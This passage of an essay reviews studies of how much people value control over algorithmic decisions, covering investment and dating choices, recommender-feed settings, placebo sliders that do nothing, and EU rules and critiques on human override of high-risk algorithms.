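| Dating, imagined | 1.30 points | 1.70 points |

The effects were similar when the human expert had the advantage. Having the final say mattered little for imagined investments and had no measurable effect for real ones, but it mattered more than accuracy for dates. One likely reason is that investors agree on what a good result is, while only the person going on the date can judge the match.

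These results don't show how much people would generally give up for control. A profit of 21% instead of 3% is a large improvement, and people might have cared more about having the final say if the choice had been between 10% and 11%. The real investment was also small, so the two expected profits differed by only 18 pence. The strongest result in favor of control came from an imagined decision about dating.

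The Dietvorst experiments also involved real money, and letting participants adjust the model's output greatly increased their use of it. But those participants were choosing between the model and their own judgment. Schaap and colleagues offered participants two outside decision makers, so they had already given up the option of deciding entirely for themselves.

Satisfaction is a weak argument for control when the mistakes harm someone else. A hiring manager may enjoy adjusting predictions, but her enjoyment doesn't help the applicants she wrongly rejects or the company that employs her. The same is true of a judge and the defendants she detains. An employer might still offer control to keep good managers from leaving, but it would need evidence that control has this effect. Satisfaction is a stronger argument for an investor who gives up some profit to have the final say, because she loses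 only her own money.

### Settings for one's own recommendations

The case for control is even stronger for recommender systems, which choose the films, posts or songs that people see. The user's taste is the standard for a good recommendation, and she is usually the only person who suffers from a bad one. The algorithm's usual target, such as the chance of a click, can also differ from what she wants. Someone may click on every celebrity story and still wish to see fewer of them. If she changes a setting and then clicks less, the system does worse on its target but may be better for her.

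How much people use such settings varies widely. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogín (2026) ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants. Participants could switch at any time between ordinary personalized recommendations and a more varied list, in which 60% of the films came from a mix of genres. They could also change what the screen showed and block individual films. They changed settings 248 times, an average of about 11 times each, and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something again.

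Participants clicked on 65.4% of the personalized recommendations and 62.1% of the varied ones. Slokom and Bellogín conclude that people prefer personalization and that variety works best as an option. But they recorded only 1,867 recommendations, so the 3.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5, but no group used the recommender without the controls, so we can't tell whether the controls contributed to this. People who volunteer to test a system with many settings also probably like settings more than most people do.

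A broader sample showed less interest. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed for one minute each. Some had a slider for choosing how popular the posts should be, and 30% of them used it. In follow-up experiments, regular Twitter users used a slider in 60% to 67% of sessions.

People may leave settings alone even when they're unhappy with what they see. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 found their feeds repetitive, but only 3 marked posts as "not interested." Nine wanted something different but couldn't say what, so they wouldn't have known which way to move a slider.

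König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, objects that configuring a recommender requires people to apply a computational way of thinking to themselves. They have to examine their tastes and values and translate them into settings a computer can use. A reader who wants "better" news, for example, has to decide how much weight to give recency, popularity and variety. König adds that this kind of control may extend the measuring and monitoring people already experience online.

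Suggestions could make it easier for users to control their feeds. Xie and Qi built a system that describes the user's current feed, such as 75% food and fashion, and offers a few directions to click on. In a test with 28 people, those who got these suggestions explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for people who had to start a chat with the AI themselves. However, the system chooses which alternatives people consider, which gives it influence over their tastes.

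### Controls that do nothing

If people value the feeling of control rather than control itself, a designer might be tempted to offer settings that do nothing. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One setting was a popularity slider that put the posts in random order. According to Hsu and colleagues, this fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale.

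A follow-up experiment by Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Some participants had a working slider, some had a fake one that showed random posts, and others had no slider. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale, and the true difference was very probably below 0.45. One reason is that most people never touched the slider, which was off by default. But the effect was also small in the follow-up experiments, where most people used it.

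People who used the fake slider felt slightly more in control, which made them slightly more satisfied. Just having a slider on the screen made no clear difference. The working slider hardly raised satisfaction either, so the results are discouraging for both real and fake settings, at least over one minute of browsing.

Hsu and colleagues think that fake controls on social media are rarely ethical, because people use these sites for many purposes, including reading the news, and a false setting can mislead them about what they are seeing. They allow a few exceptions. For example, if a user with an eating disorder keeps asking for more diet videos, a platform might quietly ignore the request, on the grounds that the user would approve on reflection. Elevator "close door" buttons that do nothing are a more familiar example and cause little harm, but a false privacy setting can cause more.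 Facebook let users limit sharing to "Friends Only" but still passed their data to apps that their friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

A control that works but has little effect deceives people only if they think it does more than it does. In the Dietvorst experiments, letting people make even very limited changes made them more willing to use the model, and this didn't require misleading them about the limits. Similarly, a placebo can help patients who know they are taking one.

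Hiding a control's real effect would be harder to excuse at work than in an elevator. If a formula halves a planner's corrections to a sales forecast, even for good reason, and nobody tells her, she'll believe she decided something she didn't. She may spend hours on corrections that count for less than she thinks, or exaggerate later ones if she suspects they are being reduced. She may also blame herself if the forecast is wrong. In the 2018 study, users often took responsibility when a feed wasn't what they expected, even when the setting had only shuffled the posts.

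### Who answers for the decision

Many people think that someone should be responsible for important decisions, and that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a decision she couldn't change. This is a reason to let users override algorithms, even if they seldom improve on them. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal scholars also defend human intervention as a way to protect human dignity.

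European law reflects both ideas. The General Data Protection Regulation lists human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions, along with the rights to express one's view and to contest the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to disregard or override its output. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

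Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people often cannot. The resulting false sense of security makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. The policies also let agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms shift blame to the human overseers. If a county buys a poor risk-scoring algorithm and a child comes to harm after getting a low score, the county can point out that a worker approved the decision.

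Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence. Walter (2023), writing about the draft AI Act, similarly recommended using human monitors only where they have proven effective at preventing harm. Walter also criticized the draft for ignoring human error, which is slightly overstated because Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output.

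The trial by Grimon and Mills is among the best evidence against general pessimism about human oversight. Workers with full discretion used the score well, in real time and with children's safety at stake. But they also had information that the algorithm lacked, knew roughly what the score took into account, and discussed each case as a team. A judge who spends less than five minutes on a bail hearing has few of these advantages. The trial therefore supports Green's demand for evidence about each kind of oversight, but weakens the suggestion that such evidence will usually be unfavorable.

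A better defense of a general power to override is that it lets people stop gross failures. A person can see that a textbook shouldn't cost $23 million without being able to predict sales better than an algorithm. A law can therefore reasonably require that someone be able to stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, without assuming that person will improve its ordinary decisions. Green's concern about blame still applies to those ordinary decisions. An agency could reduce it by holding workers responsible only for errors they had the time and information to catch, and taking responsibility for the rest itself.

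### How human intervention looks to the people affected

The people subject to a decision may also want a human involved. Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people to read about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI flagged an address and a civil servant decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI's assessment led directly to a letter.

Participants rated the civil servant and the AI together higher on ability, benevolence and integrity than the AI alone. They also rated the process with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale, and their views of ability and integrity could account for that difference. But they weren't enthusiastic about either version. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence ratings were −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

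Two earlier studies found no clear benefit from adding a human, but the person in those studies only supervised the AI or stepped in when it was uncertain. Here, the civil servant made every decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different results, though the studies also differed in their methods. If they are right, an agency will gain little public trust by adding a supervisor who rarely intervenes.

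But participants judged a description of the civil servant's role, not what the civil servant would do in practice. The same description could fit an official who approved every flag after a two-second glance. The perceived fairness of human intervention can therefore be as misleading as a slider that does nothing. To deserve its residents' trust, a city could publish how often its civil servants reject the AI's flags and how often those rejections turn out to be right.
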